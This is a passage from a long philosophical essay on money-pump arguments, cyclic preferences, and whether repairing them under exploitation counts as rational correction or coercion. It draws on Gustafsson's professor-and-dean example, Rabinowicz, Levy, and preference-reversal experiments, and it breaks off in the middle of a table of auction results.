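# Changing inconsistent preferences under exploitation or threat: rational choice or coercion

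## Inconsistent preferences, money pumps and the question of coercion

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Most versions of the theory require an agent's preferences to be consistent. The best-known argument for this requirement is the money pump, in which an agent with inconsistent preferences makes a series of trades, each acceptable to it, and ends up with what it had at the start but less money. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s, and Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes worked it out in more detail in 1955. Philosophers have mostly argued over whether the argument proves that inconsistent preferences are irrational. But an agent who is actually being exploited in this way can end its losses by changing its preferences, which raises the question of whether it has chosen rationally or given in to the person taking its money.

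### Preferences and cycles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent rates one thing above another. "I prefer tea to coffee" reports such an evaluation. "Tea is better than coffee" leaves out whose evaluation it is, and "tea is good" makes no comparison. Writers disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in someone's choices. *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016), a blog post critical of the money-pump argument, says that preferring A to B mostly means that one would choose A if offered both. Either reading is enough to describe a money pump. The difference matters more when one asks whether a preference is really the agent's own, since a pattern of choices does not show whether the agent approves of it.

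An agent has transitive preferences if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Transitivity is one of the standard axioms of rational choice, and preferences are coherent if they satisfy all of those axioms. An agent with cyclic preferences violates transitivity because it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Even a careful person can end up with cyclic preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Schumm about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and she finds the green balls equally attractive, and likewise the blue. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, with the other colours matching in each case. Each comparison is sensible by itself. The cycle arises because she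 sees a difference between the red balls of boxes 1 and 2, but none between either of them and the red ball of box 3. The greens and the blues follow the same pattern.

No ranking can represent such preferences. A ranking gives each option a place, and one can write the places as numbers, with a higher number u for a better option. The cycle would then require

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

so that A's number would have to be greater than itself. There is a practical side to this. If somebody puts all three options in front of the agent and asks it to take one, none of them is best, because for each there is another that it prefers. Some philosophers conclude that cyclic preferences fail at the job preferences are for, which is to guide choice. Critics answer that people have real preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which lottery ticket wins, and that guiding choice takes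 much less than full transitivity.

### A pump that costs one cent

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the money pump with a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays one cent to switch to pineapple. The seller then offers to switch him to onion for free, and then back to mushroom for free. He accepts both offers because he prefers each new slice to the one it replaces. He ends up with the mushroom slice he was going to get anyway, but has paid an extra cent.

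He is worse off by his own preferences, because if he had refused every trade, he would have the same slice and the cent. Decision theorists call a course of action dominated when another available course does better in this way. Paying a cent for pineapple and then eating it would not have been a loss, because he would have received something he valued more than the cent. The case is odd because he ended up worse off even though he considered every swap acceptable and most of them free improvements.

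The seller can repeat the cycle of trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who pays 10 cents for each exchange in a cycle of three stamps. After one round she has the stamp she started with and has lost 30 cents, and after two rounds she has lost 60. This works only if she can weigh stamps and money together and, however much she has already paid, would still pay something for the next exchange. A collector who was no longer willing to pay after the second round would lose only 60 cents.

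Losses of this kind can occur without a pumper, the party who offers the trades and keeps the proceeds. Someone who walks from one restaurant to a second, then to a third and back to the first, each time because he prefers the next menu, has wasted an hour without benefiting anyone else. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves words such as "exploited" for cases in which the agent's loss is someone else's gain. That distinction matters because coercion requires two parties. The diner may have a reason to make his preferences consistent, but nobody is pressuring him to do so.

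### Repair, and what an agent can do instead

A repair is a change in an agent's preferences that removes an inconsistency among them. The pizza customer can make three simple repairs, since reversing any one of his three preferences breaks the cycle.

| Preference he reverses | His new ranking, best first | What he does when the seller makes the same offers |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom over onion | Onion, pineapple, mushroom | Pays the cent, takes onion, refuses mushroom |
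| Onion over pineapple | Pineapple, mushroom, onion | Pays the cent, refuses onion |
| Pineapple over mushroom | Mushroom, onion, pineapple | Refuses the first trade and keeps the cent |

All three repairs protect him from paying for nothing, but each leaves him eating a different slice, and the lost cent gives him no reason to favour one repair over another. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* leaves open how he should resolve his preferences. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* models repair as a search for the consistent ranking that requires the fewest changes. This is a natural rule, but here it produces a tie because each repair changes exactly one preference.

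A gentler change would be for the customer to become indifferent between mushroom and onion while keeping his other two preferences. This removes the cycle of strict preferences, but his preferences are still not transitive, and a cycle can return. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a long defence of such arguments, shows how. If the onion option comes with one cent less, he may still prefer it to pineapple, and the missing cent may be enough to make him prefer mushroom to it. He would then have a cycle again, because he would prefer onion minus a cent to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion minus a cent.

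The victim can avoid losing money, however, without changing his cyclic preferences. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes two standard ways to do this. The victim may notice the exploitation and refuse further trades, or he may plan ahead, either by anticipating later offers or by resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it even if he later prefers not to take the next step.

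He can also accept the losses, since a cent is a small price for keeping his tastes if he buys only one slice a month. Checking preferences for consistency takes work. Comparing every pair requires ten comparisons for five options and 4,950 for a hundred. Pumpers are also rare. Levy quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who made the same point about the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Lewis said that there are not many swindlers and that one can always refuse to do business with them.

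### Correcting a fault or giving way

Lewis thought that a person open to a Dutch book holds two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, and that this is irrational whether or not it is risky. Applied to money pumps, this means that the loss is a symptom of inconsistent preferences. The pizza customer learns from the loss that his preferences conflict, and he has reason to correct them, just as someone whom a shopkeeper keeps short-changing has reason to practise his arithmetic, whatever the shopkeeper's motives. Levy describes this view but disputes it, because he doubts that money pumps demonstrate any fault in cyclic preferences.

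People sometimes make such corrections when nobody is exploiting them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first gave laboratory subjects an incentive to report which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The subjects then chose among lotteries, and where a choice conflicted with an axiom the subject had endorsed, the experimenters let the subject reconsider. Many subjects wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. For at least some people, then, discovering a conflict is enough to prompt a revision, and a pumper who reveals one might be helping them, if roughly.

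The opposing case starts from how the change comes about. Before the pumper arrived, the customer's cyclic preferences cost him nothing. Now the pumper has arranged things so that they cost him money every day, and he changes them to stop the losses. A robber gets a wallet in much the same way. He threatens the victim with serious harm if she keeps it, and she, reasoning perfectly well, hands it over. Nobody infers that her wish to keep the wallet was a mistake. She had an excellent reason to give it up, but the robber still coerced her. So the customer's good reason to change does not by itself show that he changed freely.

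The comparison between the robber and the money pumper is imperfect. The robber wants the wallet, whereas an ordinary pumper would much rather the customer didn't repair his preferences, since that ends the income. This makes the pumper look less like a coercer. However, the robber's victim still wants her wallet after handing it over, while a customer who repairs his preferences no longer wants what he wanted before. That difference makes the pumper look more like a coercer, because changing a person's preferences affects them more deeply than forcing a single act.

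### Three questions

Much of the difficulty comes from running together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the old preferences were irrational, regardless of whether anyone was exploiting them. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, the target of a money-pump argument is the structure of the agent's preferences, and the agent's choice to pay may be quite reasonable given that structure. Donald Davidson, one of the philosophers behind the 1955 version of the argument, later gave a reason for transitivity that doesn't involve trades. He argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length with numbers could mean, and he thought the same held for "preferred to". *Against Dutch Book Arguments* doubts that preferences should be transitive, but presents its criticism of money pumps as valid whether or not they should be.

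Whether changing its preferences now is an agent's best response depends on how much it is losing, how long the exploiter will be around, whether it can walk away, and what it would give up by changing them. An agent whose preferences are faulty may do better to walk away and think about the fault later, or never. If someone makes the penalty for keeping them high enough, an agent may also do best to change preferences that have nothing wrong with them.

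The remaining question is whether the changed preferences are the agent's own. Ferreira, in *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, distinguishes between inconsistent behaviour that comes from preferences a person identifies with and inconsistent behaviour that comes from preferences she does not endorse. People judge the second kind to be a mistake, but they may stand by the first despite the inconsistency. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), a working paper, also treats it as a real possibility that some people regard their own violations of the axioms as rational and keep them on purpose. If such a person gave up a cycle only because it had become expensive, her new preferences would be coherent, but she might not recognise them as hers.

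Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects are in a better position, since they revised their choices to fit a standard they had already picked. The experimental procedure may still have influenced their revisions. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* classes it among methods that involve some "education" or "preaching", because the experimenters introduce the axioms and then confront subjects with their inconsistencies. But the subjects could also withdraw their endorsement of an axiom and keep their choices, a freedom that a robbery victim does not have.

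Philosophers of coercion describe this kind of pressure in terms of threats and offers. A threat is a conditional proposal that makes the recipient worse off if it refuses than it would be in some baseline situation, while an offer leaves it no worse off than the baseline if it refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* reports that most recent theorists tie coercion to threats, though some hold that offers can coerce too. Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer then depends largely on the choice of baseline.

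Seven cases test the three questions: a dean who sells a professor the same contracts in a circle, laboratory subjects whom experimenters actually money-pumped, the stock examples of threats and offers, a trader who profits from one particular way of repairing inconsistent preferences, a robbery, a shipbuilder who demands more money halfway through a contract, and AI systems that others may exploit until the systems become coherent.

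## The dean who sells three contracts: whether being exploited is a reason to change

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a story set in 1955. A university has offered a professor a post, and the dean shows him three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs him only $500. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

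The professor has contract A when the dean rubs his fingers together and hints that C might be available. The professor slips him $20 and gets C. He pays another $20 for B, and a third $20 to get A back. He now has the contract he started with and has lost $60, and the dean is already hinting at C again.

The story comes from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited their example to Norman Dalkey. In the passage that Levy quotes, a department head charges Mr. S. $25 to exchange an assistant professorship for an associate one, and another $25 to exchange that for a full professorship. As Mr. S. starts to leave, satisfied, the department head calls him back, having just realised that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, which he can also arrange. A note in *Money-Pump Arguments* mentions a reading on which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes meant only that Mr. S. would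 regret whichever post he took, and weren't concerned with exploitation. On that reading, the fees only make his regret visible.

### From the lost money to a fault in the preferences

*Money Pump with Foresight* divides the traditional argument into two claims. The first is that a pumper can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences, and the second is that this vulnerability shows the preferences are irrational. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, as Rabinowicz does.

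Gustafsson defends both, and he lists what the argument needs. Applied to the professor, his premises are these:

1. If the professor prefers one contract to another, there is some amount, perhaps a tiny one, that he would pay to get the better one.
2. A dean could make offers of the required kind.
3. The professor predicts what he would choose later and takes this into account now, at least as long as he has made no irrational choices.
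4. What he should choose at any point depends only on what he can still get from there, and not on earlier plans or lost opportunities.
5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
6. If some combination of preferences forces a person to be irrational in one possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation.

The first four premises imply that the professor will pay, and the fifth implies that paying is irrational. The sixth extends this verdict to people who will never meet such a dean. Gustafsson defends it because he thinks whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, which is also why he doesn't mind that pumpers are rare. He also says the argument does not aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful. On his account, then, the $60 payment is evidence about the professor's preferences, and the professor would have the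 same reason to correct them if the dean gave the money back.

Gustafsson has further arguments against people who cannot compare some of their options, but this professor can compare every pair.

### Seeing the dean coming

So far the dean's scheme has relied on surprise. Losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality, so in a fair test the dean must announce his whole plan beforehand. Suppose he announces that he will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging $20 for each trade, and that he will stop as soon as the professor refuses.

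The professor can now use backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the present one. At the third offer he would have B and be $40 down. He prefers A to B even at another $20, so he would accept and finish with A, $60 poorer. At the second offer, accepting leads to A with $60 gone, while refusing leaves him with C and $20 gone. He prefers C, so he would refuse. At the first offer, accepting gets him C for $20 and refusing leaves him with A, so he accepts. He pays the dean only once and, with his preferences still cyclic, leaves as an assistant professor on $6,000, which he prefers to his original post.

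Planning without predicting his own later choices would not protect him. He might decide to aim for B, make two trades, and then discover that he would pay $20 more to exchange B for A.

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a version of the money pump that foresight doesn't defeat, although many philosophers had concluded that foresight defeats the pump. The dean makes three offers in all, repeating any offer that the professor refuses. In the last round the professor will accept, because he prefers what the dean is offering and nothing comes afterwards. In the second round he knows this, so he knows that accepting will lead to one more trade in total than refusing. Given his preferences, one more trade always looks better, so he will accept then too. In the first round, refusing leads to two trades, which leave him with B and $40 poorer, while accepting leads to three, which leave him with A and $60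 poorer. He prefers A at $60 to B at $40, so he makes all three trades even though he foresees them.

A weakness of this version is that the professor has to decide about the first offer by predicting how he would behave after refusing it, although by the same reasoning refusing it would be a mistake. Someone who has just made a mistake might have little reason to trust himself to choose well next time. Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that a person with only moderate confidence in his own rationality could lose that confidence after a single mistake.

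*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem by ending the dealings once the professor accepts an offer. The professor again starts with A. The dean announces three offers, which he will make in order until the professor accepts one. The reasoning starts at the bottom row of the table and works up.

| The dean's offer | If the professor accepts | If he refuses | What he chooses |
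|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 and keep A | He has A and is $20 poorer | The dean offers B | Accepts, because he would otherwise end up with B |
| Exchange A for B, free | He has B | The dean offers C | Accepts, because he would otherwise end up with C |
| Exchange A for C, free | He has C | He keeps A | Accepts, because he prefers C to A |

So he pays $20 for a contract he already held. He could have kept it for nothing by refusing three times, but he knows that he would not. It looks as if he is paying the dean to go away, although the dean would otherwise only offer him exchanges he wants to make.

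This argument doesn't require the professor to trust himself after a mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. He would then reach the second offer with his confidence intact. If refusing that offer were rational too, he would reach the third still thinking clearly and take C. But he could foresee this at the second offer, and he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would not be rational and he would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, and since he would rather have A at $20, that refusal isn't rational either.

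The sum can be large. If a one-cent difference never changes the professor's preferences among the contracts, however much he is paying overall, the dean can add more offers of the same kind, each costing one cent more than the next. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a sequence in which the agent's first and only choice is to pay $1,000,000.02 for what it already has.

Dougherty has a pump that needs no predictions. His customer, Jones, owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream and has cyclic preferences among the flavours. Each exchange the trader offers improves her stock by her own standards, whatever she does about the other exchanges, so she has reason to make them all. She ends up with one pint of each, as before, and less money. The pump works only for goods that one can own several of at once, so the dean could not use it, since nobody holds three ranks in the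 same department. It also requires that Jones's preference between two flavours stay the same however much of each she has, and that accepting one offer not influence how she responds to the next.

### Refusing all three offers

The natural advice to the professor is to decide now to refuse all three offers, and then to stick to that decision. This is called resolute choice, and its main advocate is the philosopher Edward McClennen. *Money-Pump Arguments* challenges this view on the third offer, where the professor can have C and prefers it to A. Gustafsson finds six explanations in the literature for why the professor would still refuse, and thinks they all fail.

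One answer is that the professor acts against his preference. Gustafsson regards that as irrational, because the professor's preferences already take in everything he cares about. He liked the plan at the start because keeping A for free is better than paying $20 for it. By the third offer that comparison no longer applies, because the alternative to keeping A is now C. Another answer is that making the plan leaves him unable to break it. But people can generally break their plans, and if the professor could bind himself to his, that would be an additional option, to which the dean could attach a cost. Under a weaker rule, he must keep to his plan unless he prefers to abandon it. This doesn't help him, because he does prefer to abandon it.

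Perhaps the professor cares about keeping to his plans, or about not being a money pump. Some writers treat this as a second-order preference, a preference about which of his preferences he acts on. Gustafsson replies that anything he cares about belongs among his ordinary preferences. We can then describe the options more finely and say that the professor prefers "A, as planned" to "C, after giving up the plan". Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because by the third offer the reasons for the plan have gone and the lost chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. He admits that this view substantially restricts what people may rationally care about and departs from a purely formal decision theory. The restriction is contestable. Many people would call the professor's dislike of being the dean's source of income self-respect, and it is hard to see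 why caring about that is less rational than caring about an academic title.

The remaining answer is that adopting the plan changes the professor's preferences, so that he prefers A to everything else on offer and the dean gets nothing. Gustafsson takes this to support the money-pump argument, because if an agent has to change his preferences to escape, the old ones still seem irrational. But the need to change doesn't establish that. If a tyrant fined people for liking tea, they too could escape only by changing their tastes, and nobody would conclude that liking tea is irrational. The professor's case differs because his loss comes about through his own choices, each of which he approves of, so the argument has to rest on that difference.

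Rabinowicz is friendlier to resolute choice. He regards it as a form of self-control, which people have to different degrees and can train. He thinks it is good to have but denies that rationality requires it, because what a person should do now depends on what he believes and values now. He compares a less disciplined agent to a married couple with shared property. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. A trader can sell the wife y for x, the husband z for y, and the wife x for z, leaving the couple with what they started with and less money. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has made an irrational choice. They would do well to talk to each other before trading, but the loss gives neither a reason to think their own tastes are mistaken.

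Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues more generally that a pumper can exploit an agent only if the agent decides on each offer separately. If the professor considered the dean's offers as a package, he would never choose the course that ends with A and a payment, because refusing everything gets him A for free. The argument therefore supports having acyclic preferences only for someone who wants to be able to decide on offers separately. Many people have some reason to want this, since deciding on whole packages is often inconvenient, especially when the offers are spread over years. But when three offers come in one afternoon, the professor can protect himself much more easily by considering them together than by changing what he wants.

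Isaac Levi, to whom Rabinowicz is replying, goes further. He argues that at the first offer, the professor can only predict his later choices, not control them. The professor therefore cannot choose at that moment to refuse all three offers, and he never picks an option when a better one is available. In Levi's view, the money the dean collects is a tax on cyclic preferences, and having to pay a tax is not irrational. Rabinowicz answers that one can easily imagine a professor who could decide on all three offers at once but doesn't think of it. He agrees with Levi, however, that it would be unreasonable to avoid the tax no matter what that required.

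### Whether the loss counts against the preferences

Both sides have assumed that the professor is worse off at the end. A sceptic can question even that. By the professor's own standards he made three improvements, each worth more to him than the $20 it cost. Why should he reform because of the one comparison that went against him, and ignore the three that went in his favour? If ≻ stands for "better, in the professor's eyes, than", his preferences are

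A ≻ A − $60 ≻ B − $40 ≻ C − $20 ≻ A.

His preference for keeping his money is now one of four preferences that form a cycle. He could break the cycle by giving up that preference instead, so that he no longer minds paying for nothing. He would then keep his preferences among the contracts and have no complaint against the dean. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts part of this, saying that there is nothing irrational about freely losing money if one doesn't prefer having more of it.

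However, this defence would require the professor to stop minding every kind of loss. Gustafsson's argument works with any loss that the agent minds, so a dean who could no longer take the professor's money might take his time. The professor also uses money and time to get most of the other things he wants, so those wants count against giving up this link. That makes it an unattractive repair, though it doesn't settle which of the other links he should give up.

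The sceptic's case also assumes that three improvements add up to an improvement, which the professor need not accept. That follows only if comparisons can be chained together, and cyclic preferences don't allow this. The professor's only preference between A and A minus $60 is his direct one, for A. The sceptic can still ask why a judgement on the whole sequence should outrank the professor's judgements on the steps. Rabinowicz distinguishes between deciding on the whole package and deciding piecemeal. The loss is bad from the standpoint of someone who decides on the whole package, which an agent who decides piecemeal never takes up. Calling the loss a reason to change already assumes that such an agent should sometimes take up that standpoint.

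### A fault that needs no pumper

The view that the money pump merely reveals a fault does not require anyone to gain from the professor's loss. Dougherty suggests imagining the ice-cream trader as a kindly old man who wants his customers to have the flavour they like and lets them set their own small fee. His customer Jones still ends up with less money and the vanilla she started with, and Dougherty still finds her behaviour irrational.

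In a 2013 paper that Levy discusses, Gustafsson also removed the trades. Mr. S. makes a single choice among all three posts, and whichever he takes, he prefers another. If that is what is wrong with him, it is wrong even when no department head is there to exploit him.

Levy objects that preferences between pairs don't settle how someone will view three options together. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone climbing would seem cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome. Gustafsson would say that staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, so Maurice has no cycle. Levy grants that not every cycle can be explained away like this,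 but argues that even in the cycles that remain, a person's attitude to three options together may differ from what the pairs suggest.

Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if none of its options is worth choosing when all of them are available, and benign if at least one is. A vicious cycle leaves the agent unable to choose rationally from the full set, which anyone would count as a fault. But Rabinowicz's persistent pumper can exploit both kinds, because he only offers two options at a time. So the professor can't tell from losing $60 which kind of cycle he has. To find out, he would have to imagine being offered all three contracts at once and ask whether he could settle on one.

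### Being paid to hold a belief

Suppose someone offers you $1,000 to believe that the number of stars is even. The money gives you a reason to want the belief, and perhaps to visit a hypnotist, but it has no bearing on whether their number is even. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason for belief. The professor's losses raise a similar worry. They give him a reason to want different preferences, but they seem to have no bearing on whether an associate professorship at $5,500 is better than an assistant professorship at $6,000.

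Rabinowicz's doubts about the money-pump argument rest on a distinction of this kind, between the grounds for an attitude and its consequences. Cyclic preferences can have good grounds, as in his example of a hundred options compared in a hundred respects. In 99 respects the second option is better than the first, in 99 the third is better than the second, and so on to the last, but in 99 the first is better than the last. Someone who goes by the large majority of respects each time ends up with cyclic preferences. Paying a trader's fee is a consequence of having those preferences and doesn't change how the options compare in any of the hundred respects.

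He also gives an example of a sensible attitude that can be exploited. A woman fears that being brainwashed tomorrow will make her too doubtful about some claim H. She thinks there is a 1/5 chance that it will lower her probability for H to 1/2, and that if it does, the probability of H will really be 3/4. A bookmaker sells her two bets. One costs 1 and pays 5 if her confidence drops. The other costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a refund if her confidence doesn't drop. Both prices are fair by her present probabilities, since 5 × 1/5 = 1 and 20 × 3/4 = 15. If her confidence holds, she loses 1 on the first bet and gets her money back on the second. If it drops, she gains 4 on the first bet, but she then values the second at only 10 and sells it back for that, losing 5. Either way, she loses 1. Yet she is right to distrust her brainwashed self, and changing her present probabilities to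 avoid the loss would make them worse.

Rabinowicz concedes that one can resist the comparison, because the woman expects her judgement to deteriorate, whereas the professor expects his preferences to stay the same. There is also a general reply to the worry about wrong kinds of reason. Beliefs answer to the facts, but preferences are meant to guide action, so guiding it badly may be the right kind of reason against them. Rabinowicz accepts that consequences matter when judging a preference, but rejects as too radical the view that nothing else does. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree elsewhere about whether exploitability shows any irrationality, and their joint paper leaves the question open.

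If the professor's cycle is a fault in its own right, repairing it is a correction. He had reason to repair it before he met the dean and will still have that reason after the dean retires. Losing $60 only alerted him to the fault. If the cycle has good grounds, or is at least harmless when nobody exploits it, then by repairing it he gives up some of what he wanted in order to stop losing money, much as he might pay to have a lock fitted. That can be sensible when refusing the dean or deciding on the whole package would leave him worse off, but his reason for it lasts only as long as the dean keeps making offers.

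## Laboratory subjects who were money-pumped

The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed a student for half an hour after he had taken part in an experiment on gambling. She showed him that his answers made him a money pump and asked what he would like to change. In the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, he admits that his preferences conflict but still won't give up any of them.

### A student who kept his preferences

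The experiment had offered him two bets, with points as prizes.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | His three bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 points | 400, 400, 400 |

On average the bets pay almost the same, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The subject chose B all three times he was asked which bet he would rather play, but he always bid more for A.

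Lichtenstein pointed out the conflict and asked whether it bothered him. He found it strange, and thought it showed that his reasoning wasn't very good, but he had no qualms about it. He said that perhaps he just liked "to go with the sure thing". She suggested lowering his price for A below 400, which would bring his prices into line with his choice. He replied that this wouldn't be right for him, because A wasn't worth less.

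She then talked him through a money pump. He agreed that if A was worth 550 points, he should be willing to pay her 550 for it. He agreed to exchange A for B, since he preferred B, and remarked that he was losing money. She offered him 401 points for B, one more than his own price, and he accepted. He now had neither bet, as at the start, and she was 149 points ahead. He laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this. She told him she could go on indefinitely, and he conceded that his pattern of answers "ain't so good".

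He now said he might change something, but would need a lot more time to think. He wanted to leave his price for B alone, and he could hardly have raised it above 550, since B never pays more than 400. He saw that lowering his price for A to 399 or less would work, but called it a change "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't actually part with A for 399 points. The remaining option was to change his choice. Lichtenstein asked whether he could honestly be happier playing A, and he said no, because with B he was a sure winner. She gave up, saying she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him.

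The student doesn't defend his inconsistency, but he can't remove it without saying something he doesn't believe. He also describes what mere compliance would look like. If Lichtenstein had kept taking points from him, he could have announced a price of 399, stopped the losses and gone on thinking that A was worth 550. Anyone who saw only his new answers would have thought he had corrected a mistake.

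However, his feelings about the bets may not deserve so much deference. He priced B at 400 points, the most it can pay, so holding B can never turn out better than taking the 400 points. If he misjudged B's worth to him that badly, he may have misjudged A's too.

### Why the price and the choice disagree

The student's pattern is called preference reversal, and Slovic and Lichtenstein first reported it. Loomes and Li describe it as choosing the option with lower risk and smaller returns, but placing a higher money value on the riskier option when evaluating each separately. The opposite pattern, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one, is relatively rare. If people were only making random mistakes, both patterns should appear about equally often.

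A reversal implies a cycle. Take any sum between the student's two prices, such as 475 points. His price for A implies that he would rather have A than 475 points, and his price for B implies that he would rather have 475 points than B. But he also prefers B to A, which gives

A ≻ 475 points ≻ B ≻ A.

This has the same form as the professor's preferences among the three contracts. However, it assumes that the price a person names for a bet shows how he would choose between the bet and a sum of money, which there is good reason to doubt. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) argues that payoffs weigh more heavily when people set prices than when they choose. Because prices and prizes are both amounts of money, a person setting a price focuses more on the prize of 1,600 points than on the poor odds of winning it.

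*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) discusses two related explanations. People may price a bet by starting from its prize and adjusting down too little for the chance of not winning. This inflates the price of the riskier bet most, because it needs the larger adjustment. Or people may have only a range of possible prices in mind and pick one from it. The range for the riskier bet is wider and reaches higher than the range for the safer bet, which cannot go above that bet's small prize.

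These explanations bear on whether the student was coerced. If he made up the price of 550 on the spot, he had no settled valuation of A for a pumper to override, and moving to 399 would only replace one improvised number with another. His own bids for A ranged from 500 to 650, which is consistent with this. But he was prepared to move by only 25 or 50 points, so 399 was still well outside the range he considered reasonable.

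Lichtenstein's demonstration also has a gap. People commonly ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The student agreed to pay 550 points for A, but when he later defended that price, he talked about how much he would sell the bet for. If 550 was only his selling price, he could have refused to pay it, and the money pump would never have started. But the difference between buying and selling prices can't explain preference reversals in general, because they also occur when people state only what they would pay.

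### Losing money until the answers agree

Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment that Chu and Chu published in 1990. Participants chose between bets and put prices on them, and the experimenters compelled anyone whose choices and prices conflicted to make a cycle of losing trades. The participants then repeated the same tasks and lost money each time their answers conflicted again. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit.

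Loomes and colleagues find this unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of whether the participants thought they had been mistaken. Unlike the professor, Chu and Chu's participants could not refuse a trade. Whether or not this compulsion amounts to a threat, they could protect their money only by changing their answers. Lichtenstein's student could have protected himself by stating an insincere price of 399, which the experimenters could not have distinguished from a sincere one.

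A better test is what people do once the pumper has gone and they can no longer lose money. Chu and Chu found that participants they had money-pumped on one set of bets also avoided reversals on new sets. But those participants could still expect to lose money if they reversed their preferences again.

In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) removed that expectation by also having their subjects make purely hypothetical choices, in which no one could take their money. Some of these choices were between lotteries for experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Subjects who had faced market-like discipline stopped reversing their preferences in the hypothetical choices too, and they did so by lowering the values they stated. According to Loomes and colleagues, they mainly lowered the value of the riskier bet, the same repair that Lichtenstein's student had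 rejected.

The result counts against the simplest compliance explanation, since subjects could not save money by lowering the price they put on a hypothetical bear. But they may have carried over a habit of answering that had worked before, or guessed what answers the experimenters wanted. They may also have become generally wary of long shots after losing money on them.

In 2007 Cherry and Shogren tried teaching people about money pumps through hypothetical examples, without taking anything from them. Loomes and colleagues report that this had similar effects, so the losses were not necessary. One would expect this result if the subjects were correcting a mistake. It also weakens the idea that subjects became wary because they had lost money.

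After real or hypothetical pumping, people in the same experiment also gave lower prices for unlikely prizes in tasks unrelated to preference reversal, where they had made no conflicting choice that the price needed to match. Someone who had been overpricing long shots everywhere and then understood the error would behave this way. But if people had not been overpricing them, they had applied the lesson to preferences that had nothing wrong with them.

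There is some evidence that the high prices were a mistake. Loomes and colleagues found that their subjects priced the riskier bet above its average payout. Yet when people choose between a bet and a certain sum, they usually take the sum, even if it is somewhat smaller than the bet's average payout. A person may therefore price a bet at £5 and then choose a certain £4 over it. Tversky and colleagues traced a large share of reversals to such overpricing. A lower price would fit this person's own choices better, whatever the pumper wants. It would have been worth asking Lichtenstein's student whether he would rather have A or a certain 475 points.

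That argument assumes that people's choices are a better guide to what they want than their prices are, and the money pump is no evidence for this. The losing trades stop once a subject's price and choice agree, whichever one he changed. A subject who kept his high price and switched his choice to the riskier bet would have been just as safe from the pump.

### Trading without being pumped

Experience alone might have improved the subjects' answers, even without the losses. Loomes and colleagues tested this with 175 students at the University of East Anglia, who bought and sold two bets in auctions, in groups of five or seven. The riskier bet gave a 19% chance of winning £18, worth £3.42 on average, and the safer one gave an 81% chance of winning £4, worth £3.24. Each student told a computer whether they would trade at various prices. The computer used the group's median answer to set the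 market price, then showed the students whether they had traded. After six rounds of each auction, the students chose between the two bets. A random draw then selected either one round or the final choice to count for real money.

The table gives the number of students whose prices conflicted with their final choice.

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 49 | 42 |
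| Selling: chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 10 | 12 |

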